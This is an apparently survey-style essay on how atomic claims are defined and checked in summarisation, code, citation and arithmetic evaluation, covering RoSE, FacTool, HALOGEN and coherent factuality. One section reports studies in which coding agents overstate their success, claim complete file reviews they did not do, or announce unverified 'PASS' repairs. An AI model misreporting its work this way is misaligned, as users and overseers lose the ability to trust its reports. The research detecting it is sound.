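Longer summaries have more room to match units, so Liu, Fabbri and colleagues also define a version with a length penalty. Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the numbers of words in the summary and the reference, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of the penalty:

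$$\tilde{f}_\alpha(s, \mathcal{A}, r) = e^{\min\left(0,\; \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)} f(s, \mathcal{A})$$

The length penalty doesn't lower the score of a summary that is no longer than the reference. With $\alpha = 2$, the value for the CNN/DailyMail news dataset, a summary 40% longer than the reference keeps 82% of its score. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each dataset to remove the correlation between score and length. On CNN/DailyMail, the penalty greatly reduced the lead of one system, GSum, over another, GLOBAL. GSum matched 44.5% of the units and GLOBAL matched 36.4%, but GSum's summaries averaged 78 words and GLOBAL's 56. After the penalty, their scores were 34.9 and 34.1.

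With the penalty, the score no longer measures only recall, but it still doesn't test faithfulness, because an accurate extra sentence lowers the score as much as an invented one of the same length.

### What the agreement figure covers

RoSE has about 21,800 ACUs, written from the reference summaries of 2,500 documents, and about 22,000 summary-level annotations of the output of 28 systems. *PreSumm* (Koniaev, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) used RoSE's scores to train and test models that predict which documents are hard to summarise.

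Much of its reputation comes from how well the annotators agreed. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75, both for single units and for whole summaries, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two earlier collections averaged 0.66 and 0.49.

The crowd workers all received the same list of units. Their agreement shows that people can tell fairly reliably whether a summary contains a given short statement, but it doesn't measure whether two people would write the same list.

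Liu, Fabbri and colleagues wrote all the units themselves. They proofread one another's work until they shared an understanding of the task, and then only one of them wrote the units for any given reference. In a pilot, several of them wrote units for the same references, but they report only that this made little difference to how well workers agreed on matching. That doesn't show whether the writers produced similar units, because workers could agree equally well on two quite different lists. They acknowledge that writing units remains subjective despite the guidelines, and add in a footnote that "it can be impossible to provide a practical definition of atomic facts".

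Nenkova and Passonneau measured agreement on the units themselves and got an alpha of 0.81. However, they were the two annotators, and the figure comes from one set of four summaries.

### Seven claims about a tennis match

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues argue that subjectivity in writing the units shouldn't bias comparisons, because every system is scored against the same units. But the list of units also determines how much each piece of content counts towards the score, which can favour one summary over another.

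The Tomas Berdych example in FacTool's prompt, which Chern and colleagues took from RoSE, makes this easy to see. The full list has seven claims, shortened slightly here (the prompt misspells the name of his opponent, Gaël Monfils):

1. Berdych defeated Monfis 6-1, 6-4.
2. Berdych defeated Monfis 6-1, 6-4 on Saturday.
3. Berdych reaches the Monte Carlo Masters final.
4. Berdych is the sixth seed.
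5. Berdych reaches the Monte Carlo Masters final for the first time.
6. Berdych will face Nadal or Djokovic.
7. Berdych will face Nadal or Djokovic in the final.

Claims 2, 5 and 7 repeat claims 1, 3 and 6 with a detail added. This overlap is useful for measuring recall because a summary that gives the result but not the day matches claim 1 and misses claim 2, so it gets half the credit instead of none.

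Now suppose another annotator keeps only claims 2, 4, 5 and 7, which cover the same content without overlap. One system writes "Berdych beat Monfis 6-1, 6-4 and reached the Monte Carlo Masters final", and another writes "Berdych is the sixth seed". The first summary is more informative, and it wins by two matches to one when all seven claims are used. When only four are used, the second summary wins, because the first omits the day and the words "for the first time" and so matches nothing. The ranking changes even though each annotator applies the same claims to both systems.

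Nenkova and Passonneau scored four summaries using three versions of the unit annotation. The summaries ranked in the same order each time, although one scored 0.82 with one version and 0.74 with another. Averaging over many documents should cancel out much of this variation.

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Automatic Reference-Based Summarization Evaluation*. They trained a model to write ACUs, then used an entailment model to do the matching with either these units or the human-written ones. The table shows the Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings and RoSE's human scores.

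| Dataset | Ranking systems, human units | Ranking systems, model's units | Ranking summaries of one text, human units | Ranking summaries of one text, model's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.647 | 0.557 |
| XSum | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0.450 | 0.348 |
| SamSum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.621 | 0.556 |

Changing the units hardly affected how systems ranked, but it did affect how individual summaries ranked. The defence therefore seems sound for comparing systems over hundreds of documents, which is RoSE's main purpose, and weaker for judging a single summary. This was a fairly easy test, though, because the model that wrote the new units was trained on RoSE's. An annotator with a different idea of what is atomic might change the rankings more.

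A fixed list also can't make up for a poor reference. RoSE uses one reference per document and gives every unit the same weight, so unlike the Pyramid, it doesn't show which content several people consider important. When raters judged summaries against the articles, the human-written references scored 2.94 out of 5 and GPT-3's summaries 3.76. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues suspect this gap reflects general taste more than content, since raters who hadn't seen the articles had a similar preference.

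FacTool uses the same list to show ChatGPT how to split an answer for fact-checking. With this list, factual precision is 71% (five of seven claims) if only the match score is wrong, and 86% (six of seven) if only the day is wrong. With the four-claim list, it is 75% in either case.

The penalty for a wrong result here depends on how many details the writer attached to it, although it seems reasonable to penalise a wrong result more than a wrong day. If the sentence had also named the court and the length of the match, and each had its own claim, a wrong score would make four claims fail. *CREDENCE* (2026), a general method for splitting sentences, requires that no two claims be near-paraphrases, which would probably rule out pairs like these.

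Some of the shorter claims also make little sense on their own. The other example in FacTool's prompt splits a sentence about the dating app Tinder and produces "Tinder only displays the last photos", with the number of photos, 34, in the next claim. A RoSE annotator who can see the reference summary can easily match this claim, but a fact-checker searching the web could hardly call it true or false.

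### Claims for checking a summary against its source

Methods that test faithfulness have to extract claims from the machine's summary, since that is where the errors would be. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 call these claims atomic, but they are not ACUs as RoSE defines them.

Ravichander and colleagues prompt GPT-3.5 to break a summary into "independent facts", but give almost no rules for what counts as one. The prompt doesn't mention size, pronouns or overlap. In a sample of 100 facts, the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones 91% of the time. Like RoSE's agreement figure, this measures the judging of facts, not the splitting of text into them.

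*MaxIM* (2026) defines a claim in more detail. Each claim must be a complete sentence that states a single fact and uses explicit nouns instead of pronouns, and the list of claims must not omit any factual information. An ACU, by contrast, needn't be fully self-contained, because the matcher also sees the reference summary. Omissions also matter more here, because a missing claim could be the one containing the summary's only error, whereas a missing ACU only slightly changes what the score measures.

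A claim can also be larger than an ACU. *LOOMSUM* (2026), which deals with summaries of documents that combine text and tables, requires minimal claims but allows one claim to span several sentences. For example, a summary might say, "Revenue rose from $40 million to $50 million. This increase came from exports." The second sentence makes sense only with the first, so a claim about the cause of the increase has to draw on both. *LOOMSUM* also allows a comparison of several values to count as one claim. An annotator who split the rise into two revenue figures could confirm both without checking that the summary had put them in the right order.

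*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) takes the opposite approach to wording from *MaxIM*. Its method, HallDetect, copies claims verbatim from the summary, because an extractor that paraphrases might silently correct an error. As a result, some claims may keep pronouns that the checker can't resolve.

HallDetect also distinguishes claims that the source contradicts from claims that it merely doesn't support. It divides the source into overlapping sets of passages of different sizes. For each claim $c$, it finds the passage $k$ that most strongly entails the claim and, separately, the one that most strongly contradicts it:

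$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_k P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_k P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The claim that Krakatoa lies in the Sunda Strait would score near zero, since nothing in the article supports or contradicts it. A claim that it erupted in 1893 should score well below zero. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole summary.

The Pyramid's practice of merging units has also returned in *Attributable by Construction* (2026), which extracts claims from several source documents and merges two claims if each entails the other. A sentence in the summary can then cite every document that states the fact. The number of documents shows how much evidence there is for a claim, whereas the Pyramid used the number of summaries behind a unit to measure its importance.

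Whatever the unit, an evaluation has to combine the verdicts on single claims into a verdict on the summary. Most faithfulness benchmarks assume that one unsupported statement makes the whole summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether human annotators apply this rule. They had five language models score each sentence of the summaries in four benchmarks, then compared the human labels with each model's average and lowest scores for a summary. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five models on two benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

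The annotators had evidently missed or forgiven some errors. In one benchmark, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A reviewer checked 28 of these sentences and confirmed 22 as unfaithful. Zhang and colleagues found the same preference for the average when they split sentences into smaller claims. Researchers often rank automatic checkers by their agreement with human labels, so a checker that splits a summary finely and applies the strict rule may rank lower because it catches errors that the annotators let through.

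## What counts as a claim in code and in citations?

For code and citations, researchers have mostly treated whatever input the checking tool accepts as one claim. A Python interpreter runs a program, a package index looks up a package name, and a literature database looks up a title. Because these tools accept only certain inputs, there is less to decide than in a biography or a summary, where someone has to choose where one claim ends and the next begins.

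### A code block as one claim

FacTool treats each code block in a response as one claim. Chern and colleagues call code factual if all of it runs correctly and does what the user asked. Running only half of a function seldom shows whether the function works. Extracting these claims doesn't require a language model, because markers already separate code blocks from the surrounding text. FacTool's published extraction prompts cover only the other three tasks.

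The check is harder, because people who ask for a program rarely supply tests for it. FacTool makes its own:

1. ChatGPT or GPT-4 reads the request and writes three function calls to serve as test inputs.
2. The model also writes three candidate solutions to the same request.
3. FacTool runs every candidate on every input. For each input, the most common output becomes the expected answer.
4. FacTool runs the program under test on the same inputs and labels it true only if all its outputs match the expected ones.

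In one problem from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems, the task is to count how often the digit 7 appears in the numbers below *n* that are divisible by 11 or 13. ChatGPT's program instead counted the numbers that contain a 7. For *n* = 100 the right answer is 3, because 77 has two sevens and 78 has one, but the program returned 2. When GPT-4 wrote the candidate solutions, all three returned 3, and FacTool caught the error. When ChatGPT wrote them, two of the three made the same mistake as the tested program, so the majority answer was 2 and FacTool accepted the wrong program.

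A majority vote helps only if the candidates make different mistakes. In another problem, every candidate failed to convert zero to binary in the required format, so a correct program would have lost the vote on that input. Chern and colleagues also report that the model's choice of test inputs was too narrow. For one problem, it wrote only lowercase strings, which can't reveal a bug in how a program handles capitals. In the digit-counting problem, one of the three inputs was 50, and no number below 50 that is divisible by 11 or 13 contains a 7.

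On ChatGPT's answers to the 164 problems, FacTool with GPT-4 had an F1 score of 92.11, while the best self-check, in which GPT-4 judged the code without running it, had 85.26. F1 here measures how well a checker recognises correct programs. About two thirds of the programs were correct, so a checker that accepted every program would have scored about 81. The difference in errors caught is much larger, as the reported rates imply that FacTool rejected 41 of 53 failing programs and the self-check only 20 (a separate count in the paper gives 55 failing programs). These figures are out of date because they describe a March 2023 version of GPT-4 working on short, self-contained functions.

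In FacTool, each code response contains one claim, so the claim-level and response-level scores are identical. Because the response isn't split, a long program with one wrong comparison gets the same score as a program that doesn't start, and the verdict doesn't show where the error is.

### An imported package as one claim

HALOGEN, the benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues, uses a much smaller unit, the name of an imported package. Its 1,085 programming prompts are based on Stack Overflow questions. A regular expression (a text-search pattern) picks out the package names in a response's import statements. HALOGEN looks up each name in the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public catalogue of Python packages, and then in the list of modules that come with Python. A name found in neither counts as a hallucination.

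Each import counts as one claim, so a program without imports contains none, however wrong it is. The small model Alpaca 7B imported only 29 packages in all its responses and invented none of them. Its usefulness score on this task equalled GPT-4's, although Ravichander and colleagues note that it seldom wrote useful programs.

Two invented answers to one request show how far the two definitions can diverge. Suppose a user wants a Python function that tells whether an HTTP status code, the number a web server returns with each reply, means success. All codes from 200 to 299 do. Program A uses a real library, Django REST framework:

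```python
from rest_framework import status

def succeeded(code):
    return status.is_success(code)
```

Program B uses a module that comes with Python:

```python
from http import HTTPStatus

def succeeded(code):
    return code == HTTPStatus.OK
```

Program A works on any computer that has the library, so it passes FacTool's check if the candidates are right. But PyPI lists the library as "djangorestframework", not "rest_framework", which HALOGEN flagged as hallucinated. Program A's only claim therefore fails, and its factual precision is zero.

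Program B passes HALOGEN's check because `http` is a real module. However, `HTTPStatus.OK` is only the code 200, so the function returns False for 201, which is also a success code. FacTool rejects the program if one of FacTool's three test inputs is another success code, such as 201. If the inputs are 200, 404 and 500, program B passes both checks even though it is wrong.

Ravichander and colleagues found false alarms like the one for program A when they traced flagged names in training data. PyPI lists some of the flagged packages under another name, and other flagged names referred to a file in the programmer's own project. They looked closely at only five names per model, so the share of false alarms is unclear.

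The Python interpreter could also be used to check imports, with a different result for program A. In *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations in code, a model replaces a real import with a fake one that must trigger a Python error for a missing module or name. Program A produces no such error when Django REST framework is installed.

The best argument for looking at packages separately is security. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who notices a commonly invented name can publish a malicious package under it. A test run on a computer without the package would show only that the program fails, while a list of invented names shows what an attacker might register. But once the attacker has published the package, its name is in PyPI and HALOGEN's lookup accepts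 it.

Checking only import statements also misses invented functions inside real packages. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks code for three kinds of error: installation commands for packages that don't exist, imports of invented packages or functions, and calls that use invented functions or arguments. Errors in calls were the most common.

They again choose the unit to suit the tool. They verify single claims in law, medicine and research, but they judge a coding response as a whole. A program can define its own functions, and a web search for one of those would find nothing, so the checker would falsely report a hallucination. Their judge, GPT-5-mini with web search, therefore reads the complete response and fails it if it contains any of the three errors.

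GPT-5 failed in 50.3% of its coding responses under this rule, whereas HALOGEN gave the much older GPT-4 a hallucination score of 4%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that models got worse. HalluHard's figure is a share of responses, while HALOGEN's is an average share of packages. HalluHard also counts more kinds of error and uses different questions.

### What researchers mean by code hallucination

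These benchmarks all claim to measure hallucination in code, but researchers don't agree on what that is.

Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTD*, use the term for any code that doesn't solve the problem in the prompt. They argue that the outcome is what matters in practice, whatever caused it. By their count, about 78% of incorrect programs from modern models have logical errors, meaning they run but give the wrong result.

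Miranda-Pena and colleagues reserve the term "hallucination" for code that would work if the nonexistent functions or arguments it uses were real. They treat the real libraries and any context the user provides as the facts. An invented package or parameter contradicts those facts, but a syntax error, which they compare to a grammatical mistake, does not. On three benchmarks that require libraries, models used features that don't exist in 8.1% to 40% of responses.

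The widest definition comes from a survey by Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, which sorts hallucinations into syntax errors, crashes, wrong results and poor quality. Poor quality includes security weaknesses and "code smell", such as leftover code that never runs, so a program can give the right answer every time and still contain a hallucination under this definition.

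The table applies four of these definitions to programs A and B and to two more invented answers to the same request.

| Program | Runs and gives right answers (FacTool, Voronkova and colleagues) | Every package is listed (HALOGEN) | Every library feature exists (Miranda-Pena and colleagues) | No fault of any kind (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, imports `rest_framework` | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
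| B: real import, wrong for 201 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Calls an invented function, `HTTPStatus.is_ok` | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Correct, with an unused function left in | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The choice of definition also affects which tools look useful. Voronkova and colleagues consider static analysis, which examines a program without running it, of little help because it can't detect most logical errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that it caught between 14% and 85% of library hallucinations, depending on the model and benchmark, and they recommend it as a partial remedy that needs few resources. These views are compatible because they concern different errors.

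Calling every bug a hallucination seems unhelpful, because "incorrect code" already means that. The narrower definition separates invented functions from misunderstandings of the task, which probably need different fixes. But it can't replace testing whether the program works, as program B shows.

### Statements about the code

Chatbots usually explain the programs they write. Suppose the chatbot that wrote program B adds, "This covers every success code, and all the tests pass." Both statements are verifiable claims, but neither FacTool nor HALOGEN extracts them, because FacTool takes only the code block and HALOGEN only the import. Running the program on 201 would refute the first statement. The second implies that the chatbot ran tests, and only a record of its actions can show whether it did.

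Such statements matter more now that coding agents, models that edit files and run commands on their own, work for long periods and then report back. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) extracts claims from these reports, defining a claim as a checkable statement, and compares them with the agent's record of commands and results. In one case, an agent wrote that its change to a program "ensures tables exist" in a database. The agent had changed the code, but the new routine discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

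Of 435 randomly chosen reports, 37.24% contained at least one unfaithful claim. Unfaithful claims include those that go further than the record supports, which may still turn out to be true. Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated its success. That sample probably overrepresents errors that users notice easily, and a user is more likely to notice a broken feature than a misquoted log.

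Their detector, FaithDetector, gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the earlier record and a list of common kinds of unfaithful claim. The model finds the checkable claims itself and cites evidence for each verdict. FaithDetector reached a macro F1 of 93.06%, about 13 points higher than the same model reached with a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

Narrower claims can be checked more mechanically. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, and tested whether each final report was honest about which files the agent had read. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't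 mention the missed files. Tool logs can show whether an agent opened a file, but not whether it understood the contents.

Claims that a program has been repaired can also be false. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten repairs that one agent had announced as successful. They found the described code in the stated place for six repairs and somewhere in the project for eight. Ten claims from one agent are too few to estimate a general rate, but the test shows that a checker can treat "PASS" as a claim instead of as evidence.

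Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, extracted claims from the reasoning that agents write while they work. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a written definition of a claim as the smallest self-contained statement that a checker can judge true or false, with its conditions and scope kept. The model extracted an average of 191 claims per run across 400 runs. In a manual check of 2,149 of these claims, 93.3% met the definition and had the right category.

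Their definition leaves out statements about tests and about the agent's own edits. It includes "the existing function returns a list" but not "my new function returns a list". The same model, now working as an agent, checks the claims in a fresh copy of the original project, which doesn't contain those edits. So the available evidence limits what counts as a claim here too, even though the text is ordinary prose.

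At least 9.6% of the claims were false. Only 11.3% of the false claims that the researchers confirmed named a wrong or nonexistent object, while most misdescribed how real code behaves or what the task requires. A check like HALOGEN's would miss nearly all of these misdescriptions. False claims don't necessarily lead to a bad program, since 96.7% of the successful runs contained at least one. Sometimes the agent later corrected the mistake or the final code didn't depend on it.

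Other researchers use the code itself as evidence. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) translates an agent's explanation of a program into formal statements and compares them with facts that a program-analysis tool derives from the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares agents' descriptions of proposed changes with the changes themselves, and notes that very few earlier researchers had made this comparison for agents.

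### A citation as one claim

For literature reviews, FacTool treats each cited paper's title, authors and year as one claim, which Chern and colleagues call a tuple. It prompts ChatGPT to find every paper that the text mentions and return these three details.

FacTool searches Google Scholar for the cited title and takes the first result, assuming that a real paper will come first. The title and year must match exactly, apart from capital letters. A language model checks only that every surname in the citation appears in that paper's author list, so "J. Devlin and M. Chang" passes for a paper by those two and others. If the title, year or author check fails, the claim fails.

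Splitting a citation into separate claims about fields such as title, author and year would give partial credit when only the year is wrong, but it would make checking harder. "The paper appeared in 2019" can't be checked without the title, and adding the author may not identify the paper because many papers share an author and a year.

Chern and colleagues tested this on 100 reviews by ChatGPT, from which they extracted 186 citations. Only 33 were correct. FacTool with GPT-4 had a claim-level F1 of 95.24, compared with 36.71 for the best self-check, in which GPT-4 relied on its memory. The reported rates imply that FacTool accepted 30 citations, all of them correct, while the self-check accepted about 125, of which only 29 were correct. FacTool's advantage is far larger here than for code, probably because a model that only partly remembers a title can't tell whether the paper exists without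 checking a database.

FacTool's errors were all rejections of correct citations. It rejected a real paper on MDMA-assisted psychotherapy because abbreviations can stop titles from matching exactly. It also rejected the correct author list of "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners". Requiring an exact match on the year could also lead it to reject a correct citation when a paper appears first as a preprint and a year later in a journal.

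HALOGEN counts only the title of a reference as a claim. A language model extracts the titles from a list of references, and HALOGEN looks up each one in Semantic Scholar, another literature database. Semantic Scholar also records authors and years, so HALOGEN could check those too. A title-only check avoids disputes about preprint dates and incomplete author lists, but it accepts a real title with the wrong authors. One of FacTool's test citations attributes "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Employment" to Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019. FacTool found the title but rejected the authors and the year. HALOGEN would accept the citation if Semantic Scholar lists the title.

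### Whether the cited paper supports the sentence

A correct citation can still be misleading if the paper doesn't say what the writer claims. Neither FacTool nor HALOGEN tests this, and both leave it to future work.

The omission matters particularly in HALOGEN, whose prompts ask for references that support false statements, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. A model that cites a real paper passes the title check, even if the paper found that the drug didn't work. HALOGEN partly makes up for this with a separate utility score, which gives credit on this task only when the model declines to answer.

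Fan and colleagues' unit is a statement together with the reference cited for it, and it fails if the reference is wrong or doesn't support the statement. In one example, a model cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and says that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists and the citation details are correct, so FacTool and HALOGEN would find no error. But the paper doesn't support the statement, because SimpleQA's creators chose questions whose answers should not change over time.

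On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of claims with web search, compared with 38.6% without it. Even with web search, the source didn't support the content for 29.5% of claims. GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning and web search gave a faulty reference for 6.4% of claims and unsupported content for 51.6%. A checker that only looks up titles would therefore miss most of the remaining errors.

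Judging whether a source supports a claim requires a tool that can open and read the source, including PDF files. The result is also less certain, as the automatic judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content verdicts. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims because they had to understand the papers first.

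## What counts as a claim in arithmetic and mathematical reasoning?

In step-by-step solutions to mathematical problems, FacTool defines a claim as an arithmetic operation between known real numbers together with the response's answer, such as "30 / 3 = 10". The definition excludes anything that contains a variable, presumably because a calculator can't evaluate "5x" without a value for x.

As with code, the checking tool largely determines what counts as a claim. But a calculation is a much smaller part of a solution than a code block is of a program. A solution also involves choosing which numbers to combine and interpreting the result, and FacTool doesn't check either step.

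### From a calculation to a line of Python

ChatGPT extracts the calculations and drops units such as dollar signs. ChatGPT or GPT-4 then writes a short Python test for each one. For "30 / 3 = 10", the test is:

```python
print(round(30/3, 7) == 10)
```

Python divides 30 by 3, rounds the result to seven decimal places, compares it with 10 and prints `True`. If any test for a solution prints `False`, FacTool rejects the whole solution.

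This works well for catching mistakes in long multiplication. One solution gave 23 × 4,319,216 as 99,305,768 instead of 99,341,968, and FacTool rejected the claim.

However, a checker can reject a claim because its result is rounded. Chern and colleagues report that FacTool rejected "60444034 / 12 = 5037002.83", which they had labelled correct. The exact result is 5,037,002.8333..., and GPT-4 had written a test that allowed a difference of less than one billionth. For another claim, about 20% of $10,884,297, GPT-4 wrote a test that allowed a difference of almost a cent, which the division would have passed.

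The claim definition doesn't mention rounding, so how exact "=" has to be depends on the test the model writes for each claim. FacTool's extraction prompt includes π × 5² = 78.54 as an example of a claim. A test to seven decimal places would reject it, because the value is 78.5398163.

### Correct calculations in wrong solutions

Chern and colleagues tested FacTool on 100 problems from GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems whose numbers have been replaced with much larger ones. They used only problems with positive answers, because the others often described impossible situations, such as having "negative 5 apples". ChatGPT solved 47 of the 100. Its solutions yielded 284 claims, of which 246 were correct.

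The table compares FacTool with a self-check, in which GPT-4 was given three worked examples and then judged the text without a calculator. The last row shows the score of a checker that accepts everything. The counts of errors caught follow from the reported rates.

| Checker | Claim-level F1 | Wrong calculations caught | Response-level F1 | Wrong solutions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 98.97 | 38 of 38 | 80.36 | 33 of 53 |
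| GPT-4 self-check | 95.77 | 25 of 38 | 70.59 | 23 of 53 |
| Accepting everything | 92.83 | 0 of 38 | 63.95 | 0 of 53 |

These figures are as dated as those for code, but the gap between claim-level and response-level results still matters. FacTool caught every wrong calculation on its list, but 20 of the 65 solutions it accepted were wrong, giving a response-level precision of 69.23%.

FacTool would have rejected any solution from which ChatGPT had extracted a wrong calculation, so ChatGPT can't have extracted one from those 20 solutions. Most of their errors were probably in the reasoning. ChatGPT may also have failed to extract some wrong calculations, which the claim-level score wouldn't show because it covers only extracted claims.

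The standard for a claim also differs from the standard for a response. In question answering, Chern and colleagues labelled a response wrong if any of its claims was wrong. In mathematics, they checked whether each claim's arithmetic was correct, but judged the response by whether its final answer matched the benchmark's.

### The glasses problem

A solution can be wrong even when all its arithmetic is right, as in one of FacTool's failures. In the problem, Kylar wants to buy 5,364,765 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that price, or $3. The task is to find how much he has to pay.

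ChatGPT's solution lets x be the number of glasses at full price and correctly finds that the total cost is 2x + 16,094,295 dollars. It then sets this total equal to 5,364,765 × 5, as if every glass cost $5, when it should have worked out how many glasses are at full price. It concludes that x is 5,364,765 and that Kylar owes $26,823,825.

The number of glasses is odd, so Kylar pays full price for one more glass than he gets at a discount:

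$$2{,}682{,}383 \times 5 + 2{,}682{,}382 \times 3 = 13{,}411{,}915 + 8{,}047{,}146 = 21{,}459{,}061$$

ChatGPT overcharged him by more than $5 million. But 5,364,765 × 5 really is 26,823,825, so FacTool accepted the solution.

That multiplication meets most of the usual criteria for a claim, since it is verifiable, atomic, and makes sense on its own. But the definition falls short on coverage. The solution wrongly states that *the total cost* is 5,364,765 × 5, and the extractor keeps the multiplication but discards the words that make the statement false.

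ChatGPT also broke the definition by extracting expressions that contain x. Only three of the extracted calculations have no variable: 0.60 × 5, 5,364,765 × 5 and 2 × 5,364,765. One of the others was "2x + 16094295 = total cost". To test it, GPT-4 set x to 5, calculated the left side as 16,094,305, and used that number as the total cost, so the test could only print `True`.

Chern and colleagues later used FacTool to compare five chatbots, treating FacTool's verdicts as correct. The comparison included ten mathematical problems. A chatbot that calculates accurately but sets problems up badly would look better in such a comparison than it should.

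### Why a step can't be judged alone

Adding the missing statements to the list of claims would help, but many of those statements have no truth value on their own. Whether "2x = 10,729,530" is true depends on what x stands for, and whether a step is justified depends on the steps before it.

Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, address this problem. They start from a method that Mohri and Hashimoto published in 2024, which splits a response into claims and removes those that seem unreliable. That method treats claims as independent, which suits biographies but can leave holes in an argument. One word problem asks what John paid for six weeks of physical therapy, with two sessions a week, each lasting two hours, at $125 an hour. After filtering, the older method's output was:

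1. He went to therapy 6 × 2 = 12 times.
2. So he paid 250 × 12 = $3,000.

Both claims are correct, but the 250 is unexplained because the filter removed the step that calculated the price of a session, 2 × 125 = $250.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore define coherent factuality as a property of a whole sequence of claims. Take a problem $X$, a body of accepted knowledge $C_{\text{true}}$, and claims in the order $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The sequence is coherently factual if:

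$$\text{for every } i,\; y_i \text{ is deducible from } (y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}),\; X \text{ and } C_{\text{true}}$$

Each step has to follow from the problem, accepted knowledge and earlier steps, so a solution can't use a variable before defining it. A step also has to be easy enough to deduce, even if it is true. A response that gave only "$21,459,061" would be right about the glasses, but few readers could deduce that number in one step.

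The definition leaves "deducible" open, because a step that is obvious to a mathematician may not be obvious to a schoolchild. It also doesn't specify exactly where one claim ends and the next begins. Each claim is an atomic proposition, and a language model splits the solution into claims. What counts as accepted knowledge depends on the problem. A solution can normally assume that √2 is irrational, but not if the task is to prove it. The definition doesn't require relevance, so a correct but pointless step satisfies it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues didn't find this a problem in practice, because the models they studied consistently tried to answer the question.

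### A graph of dependencies

To apply the definition, a checker needs to know which steps rely on which. Rubin-Toles and colleagues represent these dependencies as a directed graph. Each claim is a node, and an arrow runs from one claim to another if the second relies on the first. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims.

The table does this for the glasses solution, condensed to five steps. The last two columns show whether each step is true of Kylar's purchase and whether it would be true if the steps it relies on were true.

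| Step | Relies on | True | Follows from the steps it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x glasses cost $5 each and the rest cost $3 each | The problem | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The total cost is 2x + 16,094,295 dollars | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. The total cost is 5,364,765 × 5 = 26,823,825 dollars | The problem | No | No |
| 4. x is 5,364,765 | 2 and 3 | No | Yes |
| 5. Kylar has to pay $26,823,825 | 2 and 4 | No | Yes |

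The factual precision of this solution depends on how a claim is defined. It is 100% if the claims are FacTool's calculations, 40% if each step has to be true, and 80% if each step only has to follow from those it relies on. The last definition is the most useful for finding the error because it singles out step 3, where the reasoning went wrong, but 80% is a rather generous grade for a solution with the wrong answer. Coherent factuality avoids this problem because the sequence is assessed as a whole, so the five steps together fail, although steps 1 and 2 pass on their own.

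### Filtering claims on the graph

The graph shows what has to go if a step goes, but not which steps are wrong. Rubin-Toles and colleagues combine it with an estimate of how risky each claim is:

1. GPT-4 answers the problem and splits its answer into claims.
2. GPT-4o receives the problem and the claims, and returns the dependency graph.
3. GPT-4 answers the same problem five more times. A claim that few of these answers support gets a high risk score.
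4. In one version of the method, a claim's score also depends on the claims that rely on it. The new score is halfway between the claim's own risk and the median risk of those later claims.
5. The filter removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, and then every remaining claim that has lost an ancestor.

If the filter removed step 3 of the glasses solution, it would also remove steps 4 and 5. The remaining two steps would be correct, but they wouldn't show how much Kylar has to pay.

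The researchers set the threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to keep the error rate below a chosen level. For each labelled response, they raise the threshold gradually and record the value at which the filtered version first stops being coherently factual. With 50 labelled responses and a target of 90%, they keep the threshold for new responses below the fifth lowest of these values. If no two values are equal, at most four of the 50 labelled responses would still contain an error after filtering.

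If new problems resemble the labelled ones, and $\alpha$ is the error rate that the user will accept, the method guarantees that:

$$P(\text{filtered response is coherently factual}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

This lower bound holds even if the graphs are poor, but poor graphs can make the filter remove more than it needs to and overshoot the target. The guarantee holds on average over many problems, not for any particular response, and it depends on what the people who labelled the examples considered deducible.

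### Results on MATH and FELM

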